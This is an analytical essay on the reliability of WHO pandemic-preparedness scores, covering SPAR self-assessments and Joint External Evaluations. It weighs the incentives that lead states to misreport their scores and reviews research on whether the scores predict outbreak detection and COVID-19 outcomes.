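The regional average also covers a wide range of scores. In 2023 they ran from 38% in Nauru to 99% in Japan and South Korea, and no state scored between 71% and 85%. Seven states, including China, Australia and Singapore, averaged 93%. The other 19 averaged 56%, slightly below level 3. Each state counts equally in the regional average, so Nauru affects it as much as China does.

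The region scored lowest on zoonotic diseases, food safety, chemical events and radiation emergencies. Surveillance and laboratories were among its higher scores. Low- and middle-income states also scored poorly on financing and infection control. A low radiation score may not matter much for some small islands, which are unlikely to have such an emergency and would rely on larger neighbours if one happened. At the request of small island states, a meeting in Jamaica in May 2023 examined whether the 35 indicators needed adapting to their circumstances.

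In WHO's Eastern Mediterranean Region, which stretches from Morocco to Pakistan, surveillance scored highest of the capacities. Elhakim and colleagues report average surveillance scores of 84% in 2021 and 86% in 2022. The laboratory average fell from 74% to 72% over the same period. Legal instruments scored lowest, although their average rose from 54% to 60%.

The surveillance average of above 80% is questionable. It is possible only if some states gave themselves level 5, which for early warning means a working system down to the local level. The region includes Afghanistan, Somalia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen, and Elhakim and colleagues count about 245 attacks on health facilities in seven of its countries in 2022. Richer states may account for the top scores, but for the average to be right, surveillance would still have to work well across most of a region where many clinics were under attack.

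### Reasons to score high and reasons to score low

Governments have reasons to score themselves generously. The scores are public and feed into an indicator for the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, as WHO's *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool (SPAR)* explains. The officials who choose the levels may also be responsible for the services they are scoring, so a low mark for surveillance can amount to admitting that their own department has failed. Scoring too high carries little risk because no inspector checks the scores afterwards.

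States also have reasons to score themselves low. A health ministry that wants money from its own treasury or from donors needs to show a shortfall, and one that reports 90% for laboratories will find it awkward to ask for new ones. Countries turn the gaps that assessments find into national action plans, and Elhakim and colleagues describe how the Pandemic Fund, which has financed preparedness in low- and middle-income countries since 2022, can help pay for those plans. But the plans draw mainly on external evaluations, which probably weakens the incentive to mark down the yearly form.

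Xiao and colleagues warn that the scores may overestimate or underestimate real capacity. Because the errors can go in either direction, they are difficult to correct. If every state exaggerated by ten points, one could subtract ten from each score and the ranking would be sound. But two states with identical laboratories may report very different scores if one wants to look capable and the other wants aid.

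Some of the error may be unintentional. Kiribati gave itself 64% in 2021 and 40% in 2023. Vanuatu went from 74% to 54% in a single year, and Tonga rose from 55% to 70% over the same year. Swings this large seem more likely to reflect, at least in part, a different official filling in the form or a stricter reading of it than a real change in capacity alone. Still, a health system can lose key staff quickly, particularly on a small island where one person may run a whole service.

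### A neglected measure, or a private one

In *When indicators fail*, Fukuda-Parr (2022) observes that SPAR scores are little used and calls SPAR an invisible measure of pandemic preparedness. She attributes this neglect to politics. Powerful actors in global governance often use indicators to change how people see a problem, but in this case, she argues, they have kept the indicator out of sight to preserve their existing view of preparedness. If she is right, a technically better questionnaire would not necessarily lead people to use the scores more.

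The reports to the Assembly fit the first half of her argument. The Regulations oblige nearly 200 governments to produce these scores, yet the Director-General's 2024 report on the subject included none of them. The second half is harder to establish. The scores are on an open website, which counts against the idea that they are being hidden, and people may neglect them simply because they know that governments score themselves and don't trust the results. Both explanations could be true, since powerful states have also shown little interest in making the scores more trustworthy.

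Defenders of the tool think it mainly benefits the country that fills it in. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores* (2022), which compared changes in the scores of 154 countries with their COVID-19 death rates, concludes that the tool remains useful for states monitoring their own progress. To answer the questions properly, the health ministry has to ask the agriculture ministry about animal disease and the transport ministry about airports, and it may discover that nobody is responsible for moving samples from a certain province. The comment boxes can be more informative than the percentages. In an example from WHO's guidance, a country notes that it has set up surveillance teams but still needs to finish their operating procedures.

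This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on the consultation taking place, because an official who completes the form alone will learn little from it. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the public use of the scores. When a ministry first asks its districts what they can do, it will probably find problems it did not know about, and its score will fall. On WHO's portal, that looks the same as a health system getting worse, so the countries that learn most from the exercise may also have to answer the most questions about their scores.

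## How outside experts evaluate a state

Outside checks would make it easier to know how far to trust a state's yearly scores. WHO's regional offices did something close to this in March 2015, when Ebola threatened to spread beyond Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, by sending teams to find out whether other countries could cope with an imported case. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for the Eastern Mediterranean. In their yearly reports, 84% of the countries assessed had claimed to have emergency plans for their ports and airports, but the teams found such plans in only 30%. All of the countries had claimed to have a committee coordinating the Regulations across ministries, but the teams found such a committee in only a quarter of them.

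The teams used an Ebola checklist, not the yearly questionnaire, so different questions may account for part of the gap. But wording alone can hardly explain a difference of 75 percentage points, because whether a committee exists is a yes-or-no question.

The expert committee on extensions had already asked WHO for options for voluntary outside evaluation. Meanwhile, the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments and international organisations launched in the United States in 2014, was developing its own evaluation tool. Georgia, Peru, Portugal, Uganda, Ukraine and the United Kingdom tried it. In January 2016, WHO and its partners met in Cairo to merge this tool with WHO's, and they approved the result, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), the following month. Tanzania hosted a team that same February, according to WHO's online list of missions, *Joint External Evaluation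 (JEE)*.

### From the request to the action plan

A mission begins when the government sends WHO a written request. Officials from health, agriculture, security and other sectors then score their own country with the evaluation tool. In Zimbabwe, the health ministry led this scoring from 29 June to 4 July 2025, and the outside team came on 6 September, according to *The institutional afterlife of a pandemic*, an article on the country's plans for human and animal health. This score is separate from the yearly SPAR form, though many of the same officials presumably work on both.

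WHO assembles the visiting team and sends it the country's own scores in advance. Teams had about 8 to 12 members in the early years, while Moldova was due to receive 15 in March 2026, according to WHO's *Second Joint External Evaluation in the Republic of Moldova* (2026). Members come from other governments, international organisations and universities. Experts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) joined more than 75% of the 67 missions completed by the end of 2017, according to the agency's web page *Joint External Evaluations (JEE)*.

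The experts in an "external" evaluation come from outside the country, but they can include WHO staff. WHO's regional emergency director and a food safety officer from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization led the August 2026 evaluation in Papua New Guinea (WHO, *Many hands, one goal*, 2026). Other team members came from bodies such as Tonga's health ministry and New Zealand's Defence Force. WHO also advises governments on building the capacities it helps to evaluate, so its staff may have a stake in finding progress.

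The visit usually lasts a week. National and visiting experts discuss each of 19 technical areas, make field visits, and present their findings to ministries and other interested groups at the end. For each area they agree on strengths, weaknesses, a score from 1 to 5, and three to five priority actions. Suppose a ministry has given itself a score of 4 for early warning because its guidelines apply in every province. The visitors ask for last month's reports from three provinces, and the ministry can find only one. The two groups might then agree on a score of 3.

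The visiting experts test the state's claims, but they have little time. A five-day mission covers nineteen areas, which leaves about two hours for each, before subtracting time for field visits and briefings. The team also relies heavily on documents that the state supplies. Bell and colleagues warn that a team can fail to recognise an existing capacity if it is poorly documented, so an outside score can be too low as well as too high.

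After the visit, WHO publishes a report, and the government is expected to turn the priority actions into a costed national action plan for health security. Publication can take months. Laos had its second evaluation in March 2025, and WHO published the report, *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025), in November. In June 2026, WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* portal listed 193 missions but only 105 reports, though some of the difference may be due to an out-of-date counter. Anyone who wants to learn from the evaluations needs the reports, because readers cannot learn from a score of 3 alone which provinces failed to report.

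### Three editions and 19 areas

WHO has published three editions of the tool, in February 2016, January 2018 and June 2022. The second added indicators on finance. The third followed COVID-19 and pays more attention to vulnerable groups. It has 56 indicators in all, according to Elhakim and colleagues. The table lists its 19 areas with average scores from WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* dashboard in May 2025. (Part of the dashboard still contained placeholder text, so the averages may be provisional.)

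| Group | Technical areas and average scores |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Legal instruments 42%, financing 49%, coordination and National Focal Point 50%, antimicrobial resistance 43%, zoonotic disease 45%, food safety 43%, biosafety and biosecurity 40%, immunisation 69% |
| Detect | Laboratories 51%, surveillance 64%, human resources 44% |
| Respond | Emergency management 48%, links between health and security authorities 50%, health services 52%, infection prevention and control 42%, risk communication 49% |
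| Other hazards | Points of entry 48%, chemical events 41%, radiation emergencies 45% |

Outside experts score surveillance second only to immunisation, so they agree with many self-assessments that it is one of the stronger capacities. But human resources average 20 points lower than surveillance. Surveillance systems need people to notice cases and follow them up, so the 64% score for surveillance may overstate what these systems can detect in practice.

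Moldova had its first evaluation in 2018 and scheduled its second for 2026. A country that returns after so long is evaluated with a different edition of the tool, so its two scores are no easier to compare than scores from different versions of the yearly form. *Key features of sustainable capacities for risk communication in health emergencies* compared 81 countries evaluated with the first edition and 22 evaluated with the second. High scores were rarer under the second edition on most of the risk communication indicators. The countries were different too, so the comparison cannot show whether this was because the tool was stricter or the countries were weaker.

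The Global Health Security Agenda's *Where are we now?* likewise suggests that fewer countries met its target in 2021 than in 2020 because of new indicators, not lost capacities. It attributes the fall to the third edition, but WHO did not publish that edition until 2022. The cause may instead be the yearly self-assessment form, which did change in 2021.

### Who volunteers

Papua New Guinea's evaluation was the 196th and brought the number of WHO member states evaluated to 130. The other 64 of the 194 members have never been evaluated. Subtracting 130 countries from 196 missions gives 66 repeat missions, but this is slightly too many because WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* mission list has separate entries for Yemen's two missions in 2023, one in Aden and one in Sanaa.

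WHO recommends an evaluation every four to five years, and many countries are behind that schedule. Moldova was to be only the sixth of 55 states in WHO's European region to have a second one. The United States had evaluations in 2016 and 2024, but *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) describes uptake among rich countries as poor. One likely reason is that a poor country can use the list of gaps to ask donors for money, while a rich country mainly gets a public list of its shortcomings.

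Poor and fragile states are better represented than one might expect in a voluntary scheme. Outside experts evaluated the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2023, for example, three years before Ebola spread there unrecognised.

### Comparing the two sets of scores

Many indicators in the evaluation resemble those on the SPAR form, so researchers can compare what states claim on their own with what they agree with the visiting experts. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) contains the longest comparison so far. All 15 authors work for WHO, which runs both tools, so they have an institutional interest in concluding that WHO's revisions have worked, though that is no reason to dismiss their figures.

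The researchers found 108 evaluations in 93 states that had completed both assessments in the same calendar year between 2016 and 2023. Experts at WHO headquarters decided which indicators in the two tools measured the same thing, which produced 1,445 matched pairs of scores. For each pair, the researchers converted the levels into percentages and subtracted the outside score from the state's own. If a state gave itself level 4 for early warning (80%) and the outside experts gave it level 3 (60%), the difference was 20 points. The researchers then averaged the differences with a statistical model that accounts for each state contributing many pairs.

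States scored themselves an average of 13.2 points higher than outside experts did (95% confidence interval 10.3 to 16.0), or about two-thirds of a level. The gap narrowed considerably over time.

| Period | Evaluations | Matched indicators | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | 52 | 11 | 20 |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | 31 | 9 | 8 |
| January 2021 to June 2022 | 3 | 10 | Slightly wider than in the previous period |
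| July 2022 to December 2023 | 22 | 28 | 6 |

Over the whole period, states scored themselves higher on 25 of the 29 indicators that the researchers could match. The other four, including response at points of entry and continuity of essential health services, showed no clear difference. The gap exceeded 20 points for early-warning surveillance, emergency response, and infection prevention and control. For early warning, the indicator closest to noticing an outbreak, states' own scores averaged more than a full level above those they agreed with the visiting experts, though this gap also shrank in later years.

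The average gap was 8 points in Europe, 11 in Africa and 23 in South-East Asia. Timing probably explains some of this difference, because seven of the ten South-East Asian evaluations were in the earliest period, compared with five of the fifteen European ones. Among income groups, lower-middle-income countries had the largest gap, at 17 points, while high- and low-income countries had gaps of about 11.

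States' own scores differed most from the visitors' scores when the two averaged between 40% and 80%. Bishowkarma and colleagues take the closer agreement below 40% to confirm that those states are weak. They are probably right about most of those states, but some of the agreement results from the limits of the scale. No score can be below 20%, so if a state's two scores average 30%, they cannot be more than 20 points apart. Similarly, a state that gets 100% from the visitors cannot give itself a higher score.

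Earlier studies had pointed the same way. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared 96 countries and found a very high correlation, 0.92, between states' scores for themselves and the scores from outside experts. But correlation shows whether the two tools rank countries alike, and they can do so while giving different scores. If every state scored itself exactly ten points higher than the outside experts did, the correlation would be a perfect 1.

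Studies have also differed on how closely the tools match. Razavi and colleagues, then at Public Health England, compared the versions introduced in 2018 and found a counterpart for 23 of the 24 self-assessment indicators, but considered only 13 of these direct matches. Two of the evaluation's surveillance indicators, on electronic tools and on analysing data, had no counterpart in the yearly self-assessment. Stone and colleagues (2022) compared the same versions for the US Department of Defense and, according to Bishowkarma and colleagues, found only three exact matches among 11 areas that aligned.

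### Have states become more honest?

The gap may have shrunk because some governments now report their weaknesses honestly, but the study cannot rule out several other explanations.

The largest fall, from 20 points to 8, came when WHO replaced the old questionnaire, which did not use the five levels, with a form that did. Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the earliest scores less comparable. They also cite an earlier study by Kandel and colleagues that found an average gap of 18 points in 2017 and only half a point in 2018. It is much more likely that the two tools had come to use similar questions and scoring than that governments around the world became candid within a year.

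Lee and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. They compared self-assessments from 2019, on the new form, with evaluations from 2016 to 2019. For early warning, the self-assessments averaged 70% and the evaluations, converted to the same scale, averaged 68%. The earlier gap of over 20 points had almost disappeared, though surveillance may have improved in the meantime.

Some evidence supports the other side. Nine indicators kept the same basic definition through every edition. In the earliest period, states' scores for themselves differed significantly from the evaluations on seven of these. By 2022–2023, they differed significantly on only one, the work of the National Focal Point. Changes in wording cannot easily explain such broad convergence, although the change in how states marked themselves may.

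The number of evaluations also fell from 52 to 22, which makes it harder to tell a real difference from chance. So although 25 of the 28 matched indicators no longer differed significantly, the differences may not have disappeared. Across all the indicators, states still scored themselves six points higher.

The two scores are also not independent. An evaluation starts from the state's own scores, and the state and the visiting team agree on the final ones together. An official who has just agreed on level 3 with the team has an obvious reason to enter level 3 on that year's SPAR form. If the state completes the SPAR form first, the visitors may hesitate to contradict a score that the government has already published. Either way, the scores can converge without anyone measuring the capacity more accurately.

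The study also included only states that completed both assessments in the same year, when officials knew that outsiders would look at their claims. It therefore provides little evidence about the scores states report in other years. A better test would compare each state's SPAR scores before, during and after its evaluation. If the scores fell during the evaluation and rose again soon afterwards, without any obvious improvement in services, that would suggest that states report candidly mainly when someone is checking.

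The trend may also reflect which states volunteered. The data cover 108 evaluations in 93 states, so at most 15 states can appear more than once, and the trend mostly compares different countries. Governments that agreed to an evaluation in 2023 may already have been more open than those that agreed in 2016. The Americas contributed only two evaluations, and the region's confidence interval, about −7 to 34 points, is too wide to be informative. Bishowkarma and colleagues note that countries there have used SPAR as the basis for voluntary outside reviews. Those reviews might provide a useful comparison, but they are not in the sample. In Europe, agreement worsened in the most recent editions.

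The study is good evidence that the two tools now produce similar scores when a state uses both in the same year. It is weak evidence that self-reports have become honest, and it doesn't show that either score is accurate. Bishowkarma and colleagues say that no gold standard exists, because an evaluation depends on the visiting team's expertise and a self-assessment depends on how widely officials consult. A ministry and the visiting team could agree on level 4 because both read the same impressive guidelines, even if a district clinic has never seen them.

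### Should outside review be compulsory?

Evaluating every state would remove the self-selection, but governments disagreed even over the voluntary scheme. In a consultation paper for WHO's regional committees, the secretariat (2017) summarised the arguments made at that year's World Health Assembly. Most member states welcomed the evaluations, and some called them a powerful tool for acquiring the core capacities. They liked the link between each evaluation and a national action plan. A few states had serious reservations.

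Some governments objected that the Regulations do not mention external evaluation and that introducing it might require an amendment. Others wanted WHO's governing bodies to formally adopt any new monitoring tool; the Assembly had only "noted" the monitoring framework in 2016. The secretariat pointed to a 2015 resolution in which the Assembly had urged members to support the expert committee's recommendations, and to WHO's duties under Article 44 of the Regulations. These are a reasonable basis for offering evaluations to states that want them, but not for imposing them on states that don't.

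Governments also objected on sovereignty grounds, and particularly feared that an evaluation would become a condition of financial or technical help. Supporters of compulsory review can reply that states have already accepted a duty to build the capacities, and that checking whether they have done so adds no further duty. They can also argue that an undetected outbreak affects neighbouring countries, which have a legitimate interest in knowing how likely one is. But the evaluation also covers biosecurity and links with the police and armed forces, so a government may be reluctant for reasons other than embarrassment.

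The worry about aid is harder to dismiss, because if donors require an evaluation, it is compulsory for countries that need their money and optional for everyone else. This inequality is also part of the wider criticism of global health as colonial. The Pandemic Fund paid for Moldova's second evaluation, and Papua New Guinea's health secretary expects the findings to help partners align their assistance with the country's priorities. Neither case is coercion, but both show that evaluations are already linked to outside funding. A rule requiring every state to be evaluated would be fairer in this respect, because rich states could no longer decline.

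Making the evaluations mandatory might also make them less informative. A visiting team has a week and depends on officials to explain what does not work. Officials who never wanted the visit could supply the required documents and volunteer nothing else. Even so, evaluating a reluctant state would probably reveal more than not evaluating it, and other states would learn something from a refusal to answer questions.

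Evaluating 196 states every five years would take about 39 missions a year. WHO and its partners carried out roughly that many in 2017 but only 21 in 2024, according to WHO's *Strengthening the global architecture for health emergency prevention, preparedness, response and resilience* (2025). A universal scheme would therefore be feasible, but it would need nearly twice as many missions as in 2024, and correspondingly more experts and money.

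After COVID-19, a WHO working group drafted proposals for improving compliance with the Regulations and a possible timetable for amending them (Devex's *WHO working group proposes ways to boost health emergencies response*), but the 2024 amendments left outside evaluation voluntary. WHO has also tried to bring the discussion to a higher political level through the Universal Health and Preparedness Review, in which a country assesses itself and other governments can then review the result. It is modeled on the United Nations Human Rights Council's periodic review of each member state. Health ministers may find questions from other governments harder to ignore than a technical report.

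Eleven countries had carried out assessments under the Review by May 2025, and the Central African Republic, Portugal and Thailand took part in the first global peer review in 2024. WHO wants more countries to join, but participation is voluntary, unlike in the Human Rights Council's review, which covers every member of the United Nations. A government that has avoided a Joint External Evaluation can therefore avoid the health review too.

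## Whether the scores predict detection or outcomes

Self-assessments and external evaluations now produce similar scores, but both could still be wrong about how likely a state is to notice and contain an outbreak, which is what other countries most want to know. Researchers have tried to find out whether the scores predict this. They can't simply compare a state's score with the number of outbreaks it reports, because that number depends on the state's ability to detect outbreaks, which the score is supposed to measure.

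### The arithmetic of unseen events

On average, the number of events a state reports in a year is:

events that occurred × detection probability × probability of reporting a detected event

The detection probability is the chance that a state notices an event in its territory. If a state has ten events, notices half of them and reports four-fifths of those it notices, WHO hears of four events (10 × 0.5 × 0.8).

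Suppose two states each have an average of five notifiable events a year and report everything they notice. The first notices 90% of events and the second 20%. If events occur independently, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts. The number a state notices also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 5 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the state notices an event. The chance of a year without any reports is e^(−5*p*).

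| | State that detects 90% | State that detects 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reports a year | 4.5 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no reports | 1% | 37% |
| Average number of unnoticed events a year | 0.5 | 4 |
| Chance that a year with no reports had at least one event | 39% | 98% |

The second state will report nothing in more than one year in three, and in nearly all of those years it will have had at least one event.

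A neighbouring government usually doesn't know how many events a state has, and if the state detects few of them, a year without reports is weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose the neighbour thinks that one event a year and five a year are equally likely, and then the state reports nothing for a year. If the state detects 90% of events, a year without reports is about 37 times as likely with one event a year as with five, so the neighbour can be 97% confident that the lower figure is right. If the state detects only 20%, a year without reports is only 2.2 times as likely with one event as with five, and the neighbour's confidence in the lower figure rises from 50% to just 69%.

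For the same reason, a state that gets better at detecting outbreaks appears to have more of them. If the second state raises its detection probability from 20% to 40%, its reports double even though no more people fall ill. A researcher who counted only reports would conclude that better surveillance had led to more outbreaks.

Researchers can estimate the probability that a system detects an outbreak when a second system looks for the same outbreaks independently. If village volunteers find ten outbreaks and clinics also found four of those ten, the clinics detect roughly 40% of outbreaks. This estimate is probably too high, because both systems are more likely to notice large outbreaks than small ones. Neither SPAR nor the Joint External Evaluation produces such an estimate, and a surveillance score of 80% does not mean that a state notices 80% of outbreaks. Researchers have therefore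 had to look for indirect evidence.

### Ordinary outbreaks

The most favourable evidence concerns cross-border threats in the years before COVID-19. Semenza, Sewe and colleagues (2019), in *Systemic resilience to cross‐border infectious disease threat events in Europe*, related changes in countries' core capacities between 2010 and 2016 to changes in the number of these threats recorded by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. A 10% rise in a country's average across all the capacities was associated with a 19% fall in threats (p = 0.017). Satria, Tsai and Turbat (2022), in *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control*, give the range of the results as 14% to 20%. They describe the finding as global, but the study was about Europe.

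Comparing each country with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences, such as climate, and much of the effect of the gap between rich and poor countries. Better capacities should also make threats easier to notice, which on its own should have raised the number recorded. That number fell, so the true reduction may have been larger than 19%.

But other things, such as living conditions or vaccination, could have improved at the same time as the scores. The scores also came from governments' own answers to the old questionnaire. A result from Europe may not hold where clinics are few and many outbreaks go unrecorded.

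A second study, *Are countries’ self-reported assessments of their capacity for infectious disease control reliable?*, reached a similar result using self-reported scores from 2016 and 2017. According to Satria and colleagues' summary, countries with low average scores had a significantly higher risk of poor infectious disease outcomes. Surveillance scores could not have contributed much to this result, because they hardly differed between countries. They averaged 94% among the 72 countries that reported them for 2016 and 90% among the 84 that reported them for 2017. When nearly all countries rate their surveillance so highly, the scores cannot distinguish those that notice outbreaks from those that don't.

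Differences in wealth also make it hard to tell whether the scores predict outcomes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations*, found that high-income countries scored themselves 87% on average in 2019 and low-income countries 45%. External evaluation scores also correlated at 0.85 with the coverage of essential health services. Rich countries have cleaner water, less crowded housing and more doctors, so they would probably have fewer deaths from infectious disease even if their emergency plans were useless. A comparison between countries at one point in time cannot easily separate the effect of core capacities from the effect of everything else that money buys.

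### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index ranks 195 countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security first published it in 2019. Its compilers score each country from 0 to 100 using public documents, so they can include countries that never volunteered for an external evaluation. The six categories are prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment. The last covers matters such as effective government and public trust, which the core capacities leave out.

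The 2019 edition of the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. In the COVID-19 pandemic, which began a few months later, both recorded far more deaths per head than South Korea, Japan and New Zealand, which had all ranked lower. Aitken and colleagues reported in 2020 that the index predicted the burden of COVID-19, "but in the opposite direction". The problem extended beyond this index, which, as Bishowkarma and colleagues point out, borrows some measures from the Joint External Evaluation.

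In 2020, Haider and colleagues tested something closer to detection and found that neither the index nor external evaluation scores correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it might seem, because by late January 2020 every health ministry knew which virus to look for and where travellers were bringing it from. Noticing an unfamiliar disease in a remote district, with no warning from abroad, is a different and harder task.

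The largest of these studies, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), covers 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It uses estimates of the true numbers of infections and deaths, rather than official counts. The estimates come from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. The researchers first adjusted each country's infection rate for conditions such as season, altitude and national income, and its infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die) for age, body weight and other health risks.

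They then tested 28 indicators against the adjusted figures, one at a time. With so many tests, one or two would be likely to look significant by chance, so they accepted a result only if its p-value was below 0.0018 (the usual 0.05 divided by 28). Neither the external evaluation scores nor the Global Health Security Index met this threshold for infections or fatality, and neither did the components on detection.

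Higher trust was associated with fewer infections, though not with other outcomes. If the association is causal, there would have been about 40% fewer infections worldwide had people everywhere trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, and 13% fewer had they trusted their governments at least as much as Danes do. These figures are speculative, since trust may go with other advantages that the study didn't measure. The conditions the researchers adjusted for left about 61% of the variation in infection rates unexplained.

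Bollyky and colleagues conclude that a high ranking was neither sufficient nor necessary for success. Several top-ranked countries did badly, so it is hard to dispute that a high ranking was not sufficient. As evidence that it was not necessary, they cite Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic, which ranked low but had low adjusted rates of infection and death. This evidence depends on estimates for countries with little data. For Afghanistan, they estimate 988 infections per 1,000 people, with an uncertainty interval from 507 to 1,111. It is hard to be sure that a country with weak records did well when the estimates can be this uncertain.

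### Deaths that nobody recorded

Many of the early studies used officially reported cases and deaths, so they had the problem of unseen events. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the size of this problem in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. They divided each country's reported cases and deaths by IHME's estimates of the true numbers. The result is roughly the detection probability multiplied by the reporting probability, but for individual infections and deaths instead of outbreaks.

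By the end of 2021, countries had recorded about 5% of COVID-19 infections and 39% of COVID-19 deaths worldwide. High-income countries had recorded 28% of their infections and 75% of their deaths, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa had recorded 0.45% and 9%. With that gap in recording, sub-Saharan Africa could have had eight times the death rate of high-income countries without reporting more deaths per person.

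Better-prepared countries recorded a larger share of their infections and deaths, even after adjusting for national income. A 10% higher score on the Global Health Security Index was associated with a 15% increase in the share of infections recorded (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%) and an 11% increase in the share of deaths recorded (6% to 15%). The increases were somewhat larger for external evaluation scores, at 19% and 16%. For deaths, the association with the index was strongest in poorer countries and absent among rich ones, most of which record deaths fairly well anyway.

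This is the most direct evidence that the scores are related to detection. Countries with fairly strong laboratories recorded about twice the share of their infections as countries without laboratory capacity, but the indicator for real-time surveillance and reporting unexpectedly showed no association. Public trust in health workers had one of the largest effects, presumably because people who distrust clinics don't go there to be tested.

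Ledesma and colleagues then repeated the comparison between preparedness and disease burden, first with reported figures and then with estimates of the true figures. The table shows the change associated with a 10% higher index score, 300 days after a country's epidemic began and before vaccines were widely available.

| Outcome per head | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | +2% | −8% to +14% |
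| Estimated infections | −9% | −16% to −1% |
| Reported deaths | +9% | −2% to +22% |
| Estimated deaths | −1% | −11% to +10% |
| Estimated deaths, adjusted for age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

Better-prepared countries appear to do worse when compared on reported deaths. Correcting for unrecorded deaths removes that pattern, and adjusting for the older populations of better-prepared countries reverses it. Age and under-recording affect the comparison about equally.

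*State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) found a similar contrast within the United States. It compared two preparedness indices with deaths in the 50 states and the District of Columbia during three periods of 2020. In the first period, states with higher scores on either index reported more COVID-19 deaths. In the second, states with higher scores on one index had lower excess mortality, meaning fewer deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year. The study made twelve comparisons (two indices, two outcomes and three periods), so one favourable result could easily be chance.

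Official statistics missed a great many deaths. According to UNB's *Global health efforts delivering results but progress fragile, insufficient* (2026), an account of WHO's latest yearly statistics, WHO estimates 22.1 million excess deaths linked to the pandemic between 2020 and 2023, more than three times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries reported. Some of the difference is due to indirect deaths, such as those of patients who could not get other treatment, rather than undetected infections. But many countries could not have told the two apart. Nearly a third have never given WHO any data on causes of death, and by the end of 2025 only 18% were reporting deaths to it within a year.

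### Opposite answers from the same estimates

Bollyky and colleagues found no link between preparedness and infections, while Ledesma and colleagues found that better-prepared countries had fewer infections. Both groups used IHME's estimates of infections and had corrected for under-reporting, so under-reporting cannot explain the disagreement.

One likely reason is timing. Ledesma and colleagues looked at the first 100 and 300 days, and the link was stronger at 100 days, when a 10% higher score went with 13.5% fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues mainly looked at 21 months, by which time new variants, vaccines and policy changes had affected the totals. Laboratories and emergency plans could plausibly matter most in the first weeks. The two groups also adjusted for different factors and used different thresholds for statistical significance. The 300-day result for infections passes the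 usual 5% test but would have failed the stricter one that Bollyky and colleagues applied.

Another reason for caution about the more favourable study is that, where a country has few records, IHME predicts infections and deaths from the country's other characteristics. If those characteristics are related to the quality of the health system, the model itself could produce part of the association between low preparedness and unrecorded deaths. Ledesma and colleagues checked their findings on deaths with three sets of excess mortality estimates, and found the association with the index when they used IHME's figures but not those of WHO or *The Economist*. Countries with higher index scores also did not carry out more tests overall.

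One of the seven researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, so the group had some interest in the outcome, but they reported the failed checks openly. Findings from outside the model also support the claim that weak states miss more deaths. Ledesma and colleagues cite post-mortem studies in Lusaka, Zambia, as evidence that countries with little testing can undercount COVID-19 deaths by a factor of ten. The general claim is therefore well founded, but the exact percentages are not.

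### Is prediction the right test?

Some defenders of the scores think researchers have asked the wrong question. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, accept that prediction is a common way to test a measure. Hospitals with better infection-control scores, for example, should have fewer deaths after surgery. But Stoto and colleagues argue that the COVID-19 studies were a poor test of the scores. Some deaths went unrecorded, and a single total of cases or deaths does not show how a country's performance changed over time or differed between social groups. It also leaves out the social and economic damage that governments were trying to limit.

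Stoto and colleagues mainly argue that the scores do not adequately capture whether political leaders will act on warnings, or whether people will trust them when they do. A government can have excellent laboratories and a detailed plan and then ignore both. They cite a 2023 study by Ledesma and others, in which countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths over 2020 and 2021 after an adjustment for age. Of the index's six categories, the risk environment had the strongest link with mortality. The index may therefore have predicted deaths partly because it measures good government, which SPAR and the Joint External Evaluation were not designed to do.

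They think the scores are meant to find gaps in capacities that are necessary but not sufficient for a good response, so a well-equipped country that fails does not discredit the score. They don't conclude that WHO should add leadership and trust to its scores, because states cannot hold one another accountable for having good leaders.

This is a good answer to anyone who wanted to abolish the scores because the United States and Britain did badly. It is less convincing as a reason to stop testing them. Governments and donors fill gaps because they expect to save lives by doing so, and that expectation is itself a prediction. If countries that filled their gaps never did any better at detecting or containing disease, the scores would be identifying the wrong gaps. (Stoto is also one of the authors of the 2024 study of unrecorded infections and deaths, so the two defences are not entirely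 independent.)

The case that the capacities are necessary is stronger for detecting and containing a local outbreak, their main purpose under the Regulations, than for surviving two years of a pandemic. A country with poor laboratories might get through a pandemic fairly well because it closed its borders early or has a young population, but it is unlikely to identify an unfamiliar virus without access to a laboratory that can do so.

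### What a low score and a high score can support

A low score is fairly reliable evidence of a gap. A state at level 2 for laboratory testing lacks genetic tests, and neither public trust nor good leadership will provide them during an outbreak. The state's own score and the visiting experts' score can each be too low, but that is less likely when the two agree. Even then, the score doesn't show how many outbreaks the state will miss because of the gap.

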